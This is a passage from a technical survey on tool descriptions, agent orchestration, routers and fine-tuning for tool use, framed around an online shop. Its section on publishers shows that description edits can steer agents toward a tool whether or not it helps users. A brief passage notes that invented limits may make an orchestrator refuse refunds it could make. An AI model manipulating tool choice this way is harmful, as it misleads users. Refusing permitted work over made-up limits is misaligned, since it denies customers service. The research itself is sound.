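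The training therefore does use records of tool calls. Gradually removing them teaches the model to predict what a description is likely to lack, so a new tool needs only its schema and existing text. One test tool had the description "Get Walk Score", and its `format` parameter had text copied from a film database. The trained model added that latitude must be between −90 and 90, that two options accept only the exact text "1", and that the tool is unsuitable for live traffic data.

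Guo and colleagues tested the rewritten descriptions with GPT-4.1 as the agent, on tools that the rewriter had not been trained on. The table gives the share of requests that the agent completed.

| Test | Original description | Rewritten from guidelines only | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
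| RestBench, film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

In the StableToolBench rows, the test software made the correct call at each step regardless of what the agent chose, so a mistake at one step could not affect the next. Those scores measure how well the agent understood each description, and real completion rates would be lower.

On three of the four tests, a general model given good guidelines achieved most of the trained rewriter's improvement or surpassed it. The shop could do the same with one prompt. The trained rewriter seems more valuable in large catalogues. When Guo and colleagues added up to 150 extra tools and let mistakes carry over, requests succeeded 61% more often than with the original descriptions, averaged over catalogue sizes. Stronger agents had less to gain on a separate function-calling test, where the rewrites raised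 Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.4 points, to 86.4%.

Better descriptions also helped a small agent with unfamiliar tools more than fine-tuning did. On RestBench, new descriptions raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 54.1% to 62.1%, while fine-tuning the model on other tools raised it only to 55.0%.

The danger is that the rewriter may guess at details the schema leaves out. It can safely add the range for latitude, which is the same everywhere. But if the schema for `issue_refund` lists `amount` as a number with no unit, the rewriter might add "in cents" because many payment services work that way. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may invent limits that a service does not enforce, and they did not measure how often this happens. An invented limit can be hard to notice because it may lead the orchestrator to refuse a refund it could have made, which leaves no error in the logs.

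### Revising a description after using the tool

Running the tool can settle such guesses. DOCSCHISEL, a method from Lu and colleagues, runs the agent on sample tasks with known answers and gives the failed runs to a language model, which adds, removes or refines parts of the documentation. The agent then tries again, and the program keeps the version that scores best on separate tasks. On 74 tools, this nearly doubled the success rate relative to the original documentation. It took about 12.7 minutes per tool, or roughly 84 hours for the shop's 400 tools if processed one after another. It also tunes the text to one model, so the shop might have to repeat the work after a model upgrade.

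*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Netflix that uses existing logs instead of new runs. A coding agent reads records of past tasks, looks for recurring failures, and edits the tools' descriptions and, where allowed, their code. The researchers tested it on simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, running each test task 30 times because results vary between runs.

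The share of telecom tasks completed rose by 7.25 points. The airline tasks showed a similar gain, but it could be due to chance. In the retail tasks, the original tools scored higher than every edited version, though this too could be due to chance. An adapted version of DRAFT, an earlier method that rewrites only the documentation, significantly lowered the telecom score. Rewriting from real failures can therefore make a working tool worse, so the owner needs to test the new text on tasks that the rewriter has not seen.

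When Ravichandran and colleagues allowed their method to edit only descriptions, it did much worse on the airline and telecom tasks. The comparison is not quite fair, since they also removed the records from that version's opening prompt and left it to find them in files. But the limits of descriptions could plausibly explain the gap. One telecom tool, for example, returned a customer's data use and plan limit and left the agent to work out whether any data remained. Editing the code can make the tool return the remaining amount too, which editing the description can't do.

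Editing only the descriptions helped on three of Netflix's own MCP servers, where the method worked from production logs. Agents completed more test tasks on one server and made fewer errors at lower cost on the other two. A newly published tool has no such logs, so its owner would have to start with practice runs.

An agent can also learn about tools by practising with them and keeping what it learns in its own memory. In *PREPING* (2026), agents practised before receiving any real tasks. Removing the parameter descriptions hardly affected their later scores, presumably because practice had supplied much of the same information. Mixing in documentation for unrelated tools lowered the scores more.

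### When the publisher wants the tool chosen

The edits discussed so far were meant to help the agent succeed, but a publisher who charges per call also has a reason to want the model to pick its tool over a competitor's, whether or not that helps the user. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that edits to the description alone can greatly increase how often models use a tool when it competes with others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the increase at about tenfold.

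A publisher can get its server chosen more often without lying in the description. *From Docs to Descriptions* found that, among servers that all did the same job, models usually chose the one with a clearer and more accurate description. Publishers can also use the methods for improving descriptions to serve their own interests, by automatically testing many wordings and keeping the one that models choose most often instead of the one that helps them finish tasks. Scoring by finished tasks would expose a tool that doesn't work, but it would not penalise a working tool whose description exaggerates its speed or popularity.

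The shop can replace the publisher's descriptions with its own. Hasan and colleagues built a small program that sits between server and model and makes this substitution without any change to the server. One writer, human or model, could then describe all the competing refund tools in the same format. Style would no longer give any publisher an advantage, but any false claims the writer copied would remain. However, the shop must maintain these descriptions itself, and they can go out of date when the publisher changes the tool.

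To check the claims, the shop needs evidence of what each tool has done, such as test refunds it runs itself or a record of past results. Some systems similarly describe agents based on their past work. If two refund services do the same job, it is simpler for a programmer to compare their prices and reliability and connect only one, so the orchestrator doesn't have to choose.

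## Can an orchestrator delegate to an agent it has never worked with?

Suppose the shop connects the delivery company's returns agent. The orchestrator can send it cases as soon as the agent's description is in context, but deciding which cases to send is harder. The shop has months of logs on the two models it already uses, a cheap one that follows the shop's written returns procedure and a stronger, more expensive one, but it has no record of the new agent's work.

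### An ability is harder to describe than an interface

Unlike a tool's parameters, an agent's ability is a matter of degree and varies by task. Even a label like "good at coding" can mislead. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on two coding tests. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest problems, GPT-5 scored 82.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46.5%. On BigCodeBench, which asks for code that combines many different functions, Claude scored 37.2% and GPT-5 scored 32.8%. The second gap is only six or seven of 148 questions, but GPT-5's 36-point lead on the first test would still be a poor guide for an orchestrator assigning work like the second.

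An agent's performance also depends on how its owner runs it. When Nielsen and colleagues capped replies at 4,096 tokens and set reasoning to its minimum, GPT-5's LiveCodeBench score fell to 57.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 67.2% to 40.1%. An owner could make the same change to save money and leave the agent's card unchanged.

### Three claims that sound alike

When researchers write that an orchestrator generalises to other workers, they may mean any of three things.

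| Claim | What the test changes | The shop's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| It works with fewer workers | Removes some workers that it trained with | The expensive model is unavailable for a day |
| It works with an added worker | Puts one newcomer beside familiar workers | The returns agent joins the two models |
| It works with a new pool | Replaces every worker | The shop moves all its work to new suppliers |

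An orchestrator can cope with fewer workers without being able to judge an unfamiliar one. A new pool forces it to use unfamiliar workers, but this is not simply a harder version of adding one worker, because the orchestrator can ignore a single new worker and score exactly as before with the ones it knows. The shop is adding a worker, but the four trained orchestrators compared below (Conductor, ToolOrchestra, ParaManager and DeOrch) were tested with fewer workers or a new pool.

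### Workers as numbers

Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a 7-billion-parameter model that directs much larger ones. For each question it writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the number of the worker that should carry it out, and a list of the earlier results that worker may read. Nielsen and colleagues trained Conductor by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They sampled 64 plans per question, ran them, and gave the highest reward to plans that ended in a correct answer.

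Conductor's prompt identifies the workers only as "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on. Nielsen and colleagues left out the names so that Conductor would explore the whole pool without favouring models it had heard of. Apart from four sample plans in the prompt, Conductor can learn what each model is good at only through training, which stores that knowledge in its weights. For example, it learned to have Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 plan the solution to a contest problem and GPT-5 write the final code.

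To make Conductor more flexible, Nielsen and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it on questions that each came with a random subset of its seven workers. According to the paper's abstract, the result adapts to "arbitrary sets of open- and closed-source agents", but the two tests used only models from the original pool. Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% when limited to the open models and matched its earlier scores when limited to the closed ones.

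That is good evidence that Conductor can manage with fewer workers, but all the workers in both tests came from the pool it had trained with. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) also points out that Conductor was not tested on unseen workers.

### Workers as descriptions

An orchestrator that reads about its workers in context may be able to learn about a new one. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to call other models in the same way as ordinary tools. To describe a model, they had it attempt 10 randomly chosen training tasks, and another model then wrote the description from the tasks, attempts and outcomes. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices between training examples so that the orchestrator could not rely on a fixed list.

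Ten tasks give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. If it solved seven of them, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Ten tasks also cannot cover many subjects.

To test replacement, Su and colleagues swapped in models that were absent from the orchestrator's training, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemma 3. They described the new models by the same procedure and kept the search and code tools. They evaluated the orchestrator on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), FRAMES (factual questions that take research) and τ²-Bench (function calling).

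| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained orchestrator, original pool | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Trained orchestrator, new pool | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 |
| Best untrained orchestrator on each test, new pool | 17.8 | 63.5 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with search and code tools only | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 |

The steep falls on two of the tests probably have more to do with losing GPT-5, which was in the original pool but not the new one. GPT-5 with basic tools and no helpers scored 35.1 on Humanity's Last Exam and 77.7 on τ²-Bench. Claude Opus 4.1, a strong member of the new pool, is a fairer comparison. The trained orchestrator beat it on all three tests and cost about 35 cents a question, compared with 76 cents for Opus. So an orchestrator can make good use of models it has never worked with. The test does not show how much the descriptions contributed. Measuring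 that would take another run with the descriptions removed or swapped between models.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) goes further in treating agents as tools. Its orchestrator, ParaManager, has 4 billion parameters and can make up to four calls at once. A typical call to an agent names a role (such as solver, reviewer or code writer), a subtask and one of three models. The reply includes a status: success, a badly formed call, a failed execution or a timeout. The status helps ParaManager repair a broken call, but a wrong answer that arrives on time still counts as a success.

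Yuan and colleagues then replaced all three models with larger ones and updated the descriptions, but kept the same roles and tools. They tested the new pool on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The table compares ParaManager with the two strongest single models, each of which answered each problem eight times and used its most common answer as the final one.

| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | HMMT 2025 | Average |
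|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaManager | 86.67 | 90.00 | 94.43 | 75.00 | 86.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight votes | 86.67 | 80.00 | 96.39 | 76.67 | 84.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, eight votes | 83.33 | 91.67 | 95.18 | 66.67 | 84.21 |

ParaManager has the best average because it has no weak set, although it tied for first place on only one set and won none outright. Someone who knew which of the two single models to use for each competition would average 87.85. ParaManager's lead over Gemini is also small, equal to about two questions on AIME 2025. That set has 30 questions, so each one moves the four-set average by 0.8 points.

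It is also unclear whether ParaManager judges its workers at all. After training on its original pool, it divided its calls almost equally among the three models, at 34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%. Yuan and colleagues think this shows that it uses the models' complementary strengths. It could equally mean that ParaManager barely distinguishes between the models and gains mostly from having several of them check each other's work. Such an orchestrator would adjust easily to a new pool of strong models, but it would also give a third of the work to a weak new model.

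### Planning without knowing the workers

Wu and Lu's system, DeOrch, keeps knowledge of the workers out of the planning model altogether. It handles a task in four steps:

1. A planner with 8 billion parameters splits the task into subtasks. At this point it has no information about the workers.
2. A separate program, the matcher, estimates how well the current workers could handle each subtask. It passes the planner six numbers, with no names and no count of workers.
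3. The planner decides how to tackle each subtask. It can use one worker, combine several answers, hold a debate, have one worker choose among the others' answers, or have reviewers correct a draft.
4. The matcher picks the workers.

The matcher gets its knowledge from a fixed set of 55,676 test questions, which Wu and Lu call probes. Each worker answers every probe once, and the program records a 1 for success and a 0 for failure. To judge a worker for a new subtask, it takes a weighted average of these results:

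```
suitability of worker w for subtask s =
    sum over probes j of  weight(j, s) × result(w, j)
```

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for probes whose embeddings are closer to the subtask's. With Wu and Lu's settings, a probe with a similarity of 0.95 counts about 2.7 times as much as one at 0.90. The program also reduces the weight of probes that have many near-duplicates, so that a thousand versions of one question cannot outweigh all the other probes.

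An invented case with three relevant probes and two workers shows the arithmetic.

| Probe | Weight | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide a claim for a damaged parcel | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Book a courier | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct an address | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Suitability | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Worker A is the better choice if only one worker is used, because worker B would succeed on the 0.3 share where A fails but fail on the 0.5 share where only A succeeds. The planner receives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 as three of its six numbers. The other three measure how much further workers could add, how evenly they would add it, and how closely the probes resemble the subtask. Adding a third worker adds a column to the table and doesn't require retraining the planner or the matcher.

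Wu and Lu tested whether an orchestrator can delegate to unfamiliar agents by training one with six small open models, then replacing them with four others. They also trained their own version of Conductor with the original six. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| System | Original six workers | Four new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| All workers answer, the strongest combines | 46.0 | 47.5 |
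| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| DeOrch | 51.5 | 50.2 |

Conductor's result follows from storing its knowledge of workers in its weights. Wu and Lu gave the four newcomers numbers that had belonged to old workers and told Conductor that the pool now had four members. Conductor kept assigning work according to what it had learned about the previous holders of those numbers. DeOrch's plans contain nothing about particular workers that could become outdated, and its matcher had fresh results for each newcomer.

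The two pools differ in strength, so the drop from 44.0 to 40.9 does not measure the effect of unfamiliar workers. Each system's lead over the best single worker in the same pool is more informative. Conductor's lead shrank from 4.8 points to 0.1, and DeOrch's from 12.3 to 9.4. The comparison also puts Conductor at a disadvantage, because it had no way to identify the new workers. An orchestrator that reads descriptions, like ToolOrchestra's, would have been a closer competitor, but Wu and Lu did not include one.

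Most of DeOrch's performance seems to come from how it divides up tasks. With the original pool, a version that gave every subtask to a single worker still averaged 50.4, using only 1.68 worker calls per task instead of 5.35. The matcher added little in a separate test, where the worker it chose was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for always using the strongest worker. On kinds of task that the probes did not cover, the figures were 75.5% and 75.3%. A perfect chooser would have reached 82.7% in the first case and 87.2% in the second. The probes may therefore reveal whether a newcomer is the strongest worker, but they are much less useful for finding the particular jobs it does best.

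Wu and Lu also let the matcher adjust its estimates after each finished task, and the average rose from 51.3 to 52.9 over 15,000 tasks. The adjustments apply to the whole pool instead of to individual workers, so a new worker would benefit from them immediately.

### One newcomer and a fixed router

The closest test of the shop's situation comes from routers, simpler programs that send each question to one model and do no planning. A router normally learns from records of which models answered which questions well, and a new model has no such records. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

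Xu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteProfile*, trained two routers on the records of seven models, froze them, and then added an eighth, Mistral Small. The routers received a profile of the newcomer that Xu and colleagues built from public information: its model family, a description, its published benchmark scores and the subjects of those benchmarks. To measure whether a router made use of the newcomer, they counted the questions that it both received and answered correctly:

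```
integration rate = questions sent to the new model and answered correctly
                   / all questions

                 = share of questions sent to the new model
                   × its accuracy on those questions
```

If a router sends 50 of 200 questions to the newcomer and it gets 30 right, the rate is 0.15, or 25% times 60%.

Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of model profile. The simplest combines the public facts about a model into one text. Others use a graph that links each model to its family and its benchmarks, and blend each model's profile with those of its neighbours over one or more steps. A new model's profile then resembles those of related models whose records the router has learned from.

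| Profile of the newcomer | Router | Integration rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Either | 0.000 | 0.532 |
| Text blended over two steps | GraphRouter | 0.000 | 0.610 |
| Embeddings blended over one step | GraphRouter | 0.198 | 0.527 |
| Embeddings blended over three steps | GraphRouter | 0.411 | 0.613 |
| Embeddings blended over three steps | MLPRouter | 0.272 | 0.624 |

With plain text, both routers in effect ignored the new agent. A rate of zero could also mean that the agent received questions and got them all wrong, but that is very unlikely. The profile also has to suit the router. One profile that Xu and colleagues built with a trained graph model had a rate of 0.400 with GraphRouter and zero with MLPRouter.

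The table also shows that selecting the newcomer does not necessarily improve the overall score. With embeddings blended over one step, the newcomer correctly answered about a fifth of all the questions, yet the overall score was slightly lower than with plain text, where it answered none. Another model would presumably have got many of those questions right anyway. With text blended over two steps, GraphRouter ignored the newcomer and scored 0.610, almost as high as that router's best result. The integration rate can also increase when the newcomer is overused, since a router that sent it every question would get the highest rate possible, equal to the newcomer's own accuracy.

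The shop should therefore run the same cases with and without the returns agent and count how many outcomes change. If 12 cases that used to fail now succeed and 9 that used to succeed now fail, the net gain is three cases, regardless of how many the agent handled.

Xu and colleagues ran each test once and added only one model. Their rates also varied erratically: for MLPRouter, embeddings blended over one, two and three steps gave rates of 0.283, 0.020 and 0.272, so the exact ranking of profiles may be partly due to chance. The failure of plain text does not apply directly to orchestrators, because these routers compare embeddings, whereas an orchestrator is a language model that can read a description and reason about it.

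### A memory of a few dozen runs

Ungraded past results can help a language model choose a worker. In *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between a quick direct answer from GPT-4o and a slow agent that uses tools. They ran both on 87 questions and stored each question, both answers and the time each took, but not the correct answers. For each new question, a program looks up the most similar stored ones. A language model reads them and follows a fixed list of criteria to pick the direct answer or the agent.

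Wang and colleagues scored the choices from 0 to 1 and compared this method with a router that read only general descriptions of GPT-4o and the agent. Their three question sets were the 87 stored questions, paraphrases of them, and new questions. The first two sets make the memory look better than it would in use.

| Model that chooses | Descriptions only, all sets | Memory and criteria, all sets | Descriptions only, new questions | Memory and criteria, new questions |
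|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

On new questions, only GPT-5 gained from the memory, and it had started far behind the other two. The accuracy and time results also suggest a limited benefit. Direct answers to the new questions were right 64% of the time and took 4.5 seconds on average, while the agent was right 87% of the time and took 232 seconds. Wang and colleagues' router scored 77% in 92 seconds. Sending a random 38% of the questions to the agent would take equally long and score about 73%, so the router's choices added roughly four points.

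Such a small memory has the advantage of being quick to build. The agent averaged 265 seconds per question on the 87 stored questions, so building the memory takes about six and a half hours if the questions run one after another. Running DeOrch's 55,676 probes at that speed would take 171 days. Wu and Lu's description of probing as typically inexpensive is fair for small models that answer a question in one go, but not for a returns agent that questions customers and books couriers.

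The shop could replay several dozen closed returns cases in a test setting, once with its existing models and once with the new one. Its staff have already decided how each case should have ended, which is information that Wang and colleagues left out. A record of which agent reached the right outcome should be more useful than a record of what each one replied.

### Beliefs about named models

An orchestrator may also have learned about a worker from its training text, which contains nothing about events after the text was collected. The orchestrator could therefore overrate a model that was once the best, or underrate a cheap one that has since improved. This worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

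Su and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when it could delegate. With only basic tools, it scored 35.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, 74.0 on FRAMES and 77.7 on τ²-Bench. When it could also call other models, its scores fell to 21.2, 57.5 and 62.3. It sent most of its calls to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family. Su and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards related models, though GPT-5 may have chosen GPT-5-mini because it was cheap.

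Claude Opus 4.1 and the small model Qwen3-8B relied mostly on GPT-5 instead. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B some months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so Qwen3-8B can't have learned in training how well GPT-5 performs. It must have chosen GPT-5 based on the description, or perhaps the higher number in the name. A strong preference for one worker therefore doesn't show that an orchestrator has an outdated belief.

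Nielsen and colleagues come closer to answering this by putting GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Conductor's place. Averaged over four tests, GPT-5 scored 60.0 with all seven workers and 70.0 with only the three strongest, Gemini scored 71.6 with those three, and Conductor scored 75.6. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 scored 67.4 when it directed the three strongest models, including itself, and 82.9 when it worked alone. With all seven workers available, it sometimes asked a weak open model to check the final answer, and that model often broke the required format.

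Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the two models' prior beliefs, which did not reflect Claude's weakness at LiveCodeBench or GPT-5's at BigCodeBench. That explanation fits only if the models had the workers' names. But Nielsen and colleagues also write that they used the same prompts as for Conductor, which present the workers as numbers. If GPT-5 was choosing between "Model 0" and "Model 1", it could not have applied a belief about Claude. It is unclear from the paper whether the models had the names.

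A cleaner experiment would offer the same workers under their real names, under swapped names and under numbers, with everything else unchanged. If the orchestrator kept choosing the same names after the swap, that would be direct evidence that it relies on reputation.

An orchestrator can use results from the current task to correct a mistaken preference, at least partly. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version of Conductor to look at the outcome of its first plan and write a new one if necessary. On BigCodeBench, its later plans shifted work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini, and its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0, or about three more questions out of 148.

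## What does light fine-tuning add?

So far the shop has told its orchestrator about new tools by editing text, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It could also use light fine-tuning, which is further training that changes few parameters or uses few examples. Some developers train a model on a particular tool, so that it can call `issue_store_credit` without reading the definition. Others train a model to read definitions better, whatever tools they describe.

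The difference matters when the next tool arrives. If the shop trained its model on `issue_store_credit`, it has to train again for `send_gift_card`. A model that has become a better reader needs only the new definition. (Conductor's brief fine-tuning on random subsets of its workers was also meant to teach a general skill.)

### One adapter per tool

The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices that multiply the numbers passing through the model. LoRA freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

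```
output = W·x + B·(A·x)

W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, frozen
A:    16 × 4,096 =     65,536 numbers, trained
B: 4,096 × 16    =     65,536 numbers, trained

trained in total:     131,072 numbers, 0.8% of W
```

The two thin matrices form an adapter of rank 16. Matrix A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands them again, so the correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the input. That is usually enough, since LoRA typically matches full fine-tuning while changing less than 1% of the parameters, according to Jiang and colleagues.

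A working adapter covers many matrices. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a rank-16 adapter to four matrices in every layer of Qwen3-8B. The adapter had 15.34 million trained numbers, or 0.19% of the model, and its file was about 30 megabytes. A program can store many such files and load the one a task needs.

Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, trained a separate rank-16 adapter for every tool, so that the model could call tools with no documentation in context. Their method has four steps:

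1. GPT-4o produces example calls, an average of 75 per tool for one benchmark and 20 per tool for another.
2. Each tool's adapter trains on its own examples, once with the documentation in the prompt and once without.
3. A small network learns to read the conversation so far and give each tool a weight.
4. All the adapters train again together, blended according to those weights.

The table shows the share of tasks that two small models completed on StableToolBench.

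| Where the model's knowledge of the tools came from | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation in context | 56.1% | 58.1% |
| Documentation and examples in context | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| One adapter shared by all tools | 35.2% | 39.3% |
| One adapter per tool | 69.6% | 76.0% |

Separate adapters performed best, but placing the examples in the prompt achieved at least half of their improvement over documentation alone. The shared adapter performed far worse than documentation alone, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of keeping many tools distinct in one set of weights. Separate adapters also cut computation per task by about 92%, because the model no longer had to process long documentation and examples. Prompt caching already avoids much of this computation, so the reduction would be smaller for a system that uses it.

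Adding a tool is slow because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, their model cannot use a new tool until someone has trained an adapter for it. Leaving out the fourth step lowered accuracy considerably, so adding `issue_store_credit` may also mean retraining the adapters of other tools. If the payment company renames `amount`, the adapter will keep producing the old name until the shop trains it on new examples, because there is no text to edit.

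A hypernetwork, a model trained to produce adapters for another model, might remove the wait by reading a description and outputting an adapter in one pass. *vSFT* (2026) points out that developers could then store and edit a tool's entry as text and turn it into weights only when needed. *LatentSkill* (2026) applies the idea to skills, where earlier work had trained a separate adapter for each one. The evidence for tools is discouraging so far. In *Meta-Tool* (2026), a hypernetwork produced working adapters for a small model, but they added no benefit when the prompt already contained documentation and five examples. The adapters might still be useful as a replacement for the prompt, which this comparison did not test.

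### Tools as new words

A language model chooses each token by comparing its internal state with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. *ToolkenGPT* (2023) adds one vector per tool and trains only those vectors. When the model produces the token for `issue_refund`, the program switches the model to filling in that tool's arguments. With vectors of length 4,096, the shop's 400 tools would need 1.6 million trained numbers, about a tenth as many as one of Qiu and colleagues' adapters has.

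Each tool's vector must be trained on example calls before the model can use the tool. *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) shortens this training by starting each vector from the average of the vectors for related ordinary words. The token for `issue_refund` might start near "refund" instead of at a random point.

Large catalogues are another difficulty, since every tool adds a token to the vocabulary and the new tokens have no relation to each other. *ToolWeaver* (2026) instead gives each tool a short sequence of shared codes, and reports tests on nearly 47,000 tools. This saves space because, for example, three-part codes with 37 possible values in each position would give 50,653 combinations from only 111 new tokens. Similar tools can also share part of their codes.

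In *TInR*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained tool documentation into the model's weights. Their model learned to name a tool's token after reading its documentation, to reproduce the documentation from the token, and to write correct calls. With more than 100 tools, it handled more requests per minute than a model that read the documentation in its prompt. *LoSemB* (2025) notes that such methods need new tokens and another round of fine-tuning on the documentation for each added tool.

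Xu and colleagues also used GPT-5 to alter the names and descriptions of tools and parameters in their test set. Accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 58.3%. They attribute the small drop to a step in which the model refers to the documentation of its chosen tools before filling in the parameters. They expect larger changes to require further training.

### Small parts around a frozen model

In *Chain-of-Tools*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) kept the language model frozen and trained three small programs that use its internal state. One decides whether to call a tool before each new token of the answer. The other two are encoders for an embedding search, one for the current request and one for the tools' descriptions. The frozen model then fills in the arguments, using examples in its prompt.

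As with other embedding searches, a new or reworded tool needs one fresh embedding and no training.

Wu and colleagues tested this with questions about facts in a knowledge base, treating each kind of fact as a tool. Of the 1,836 tools, 999 appeared in the 10,483 training questions and 837 did not. The table shows how often each method picked the right tool with LLaMA 2 7B, a 2023 model.

| Method | Tools seen in training | Unseen tools |
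|---|---|---|
| ToolkenGPT | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Chain-of-Tools | 35.1% | 10.4% |

A random pick from the whole catalogue would be right about 0.05% of the time, so the encoders learned something that transfers. But the right unseen tool was among the top five candidates only 33.7% of the time. At that rate, the shop's model would not be given the right tool for about two in three customers.

The quality of the training examples matters a great deal. In another test with 234 tools, Chain-of-Tools scored 93.8% after training on 19,000 examples from the original dataset, and 43.6% after training on 8,095 that ChatGPT had written. An owner with a new tool usually has only generated examples, so the shop could expect a score closer to the lower figure if it trained on its own tools.

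### Training a model to read

The general approach trains a model on many tools in the hope that it will handle others. Tang and colleagues built ToolAlpaca for this purpose in 2023, using about 3,000 simulated cases. Data quality is a weakness of such collections. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) cites a check that found a 33% parameter error rate in datasets like ToolAlpaca's.

A model trained on many tools may still not learn to read their descriptions. If every training request for money back leads to a function with "refund" in its name, the model can succeed by matching names. *Hammer* (2024) prevents this by masking function names during training. If `issue_refund` is replaced with a meaningless string such as `q7_xv`, the model has only the description to tell it what the function does. The real names are restored when the model is in use.

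Masking does not make up for a weaker model. In Xu and colleagues' tests on tools from a separate benchmark, Hammer 2.1 with 7 billion parameters got 12.1% of calls exactly right, while Qwen3-8B, a general model with built-in tool support, got 17.5%. Both models chose from the same search results, so the difference came from how they used them.

He and colleagues instead addressed the problem that a model may keep its old habits when a better tool appears. They trained the model on paired examples. In one kind of pair, the same request appears first without a suitable tool, so the model should answer directly, and then with one, which it should call. In the other kind, the model first has only a weak tool and then also a strong one. For example, a weak restaurant search might return ten names, and the strong one would add what each restaurant serves. The model also learned to rank the available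 tools before writing a call.

GPT-4o expanded 800 existing cases by generating more tools and requests, for a total of 1,633 tools and 33,286 examples. Training took up to 15 hours on four graphics processors. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool after training.

| Training | Right tool chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5% |
| The 800 original cases | 48.1% |
| One example from each pair | 60.5% |
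| Full pairs, with ranking | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 75.9% |

These averages include requests that were already in the training data, paired with a different set of tools. When both the request and the tool were new, full pairs beat half pairs by only 2.8 points. On requests seen in training, the gain was 18.4 points with unseen tools and 34.1 with seen ones. The shop's customers rarely repeat a sentence from the training data, so the 2.8-point gain is the better guide. Light training can also make a model worse. Mistral 7B's score fell from 45.3% to 18.3% after it was trained on the 800 original cases.

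*GenTool* also reports a 67% performance drop when models train only on cases similar to the test set. The drop is in percentage points of tool-selection accuracy, compared with models trained on all the data. It ranged from 59 to 73 points across four models and averaged about 68. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 17.1% instead of 90.2%. Three of the four models did worse than they had with no training.

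He and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised tools without understanding them. Their training data suggests how this could happen. Some training cases paired a test request with a list that had no suitable tool, so the correct response was to answer directly. The test then offered a suitable tool for the same request, and a model that had memorised the direct answer would ignore the tool. A shop could make the same mistake by training on last year's logs, in which every customer who wanted another mug got an apology because `issue_store_credit` did not exist yet.

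### Training on tools that change

*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to handle outdated tool definitions. The prompt always contained the old definitions, while the server ran versions in which GPT-4 had changed names, parameters and response formats. When the model called a function that no longer existed, the server returned an error message naming the newer one to use instead. The model could try that function and, if it worked, write a corrected description into its context.

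Chen and colleagues collected training data with a search method that tries several next steps at each point and explores the promising ones further. The search produced about 30,000 runs for each model, and the models learned from the successful ones. The comparison models trained on runs from the same search, but with tools that never changed. The table gives success rates on the easier of two sets of questions.

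| Model | Definitions correct | Tools changed, as in training | Tools changed in new ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 35.5% | 31.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on fixed tools | 70.2% | 37.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on changing tools | 66.7% | 66.2% | 61.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no extra training | 65.2% | 63.5% | 60.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning doubled the small model's score when the tool definitions were correct, but most of that gain disappeared when they went out of date. Training on changing tools gave a score 3.5 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning with correct definitions, but kept nearly all of the gain with outdated ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to respond to errors. Without the method's reflection on failed calls, the score fell from 61.6% to 41.7%, and without the corrected descriptions it fell to 55.4%.

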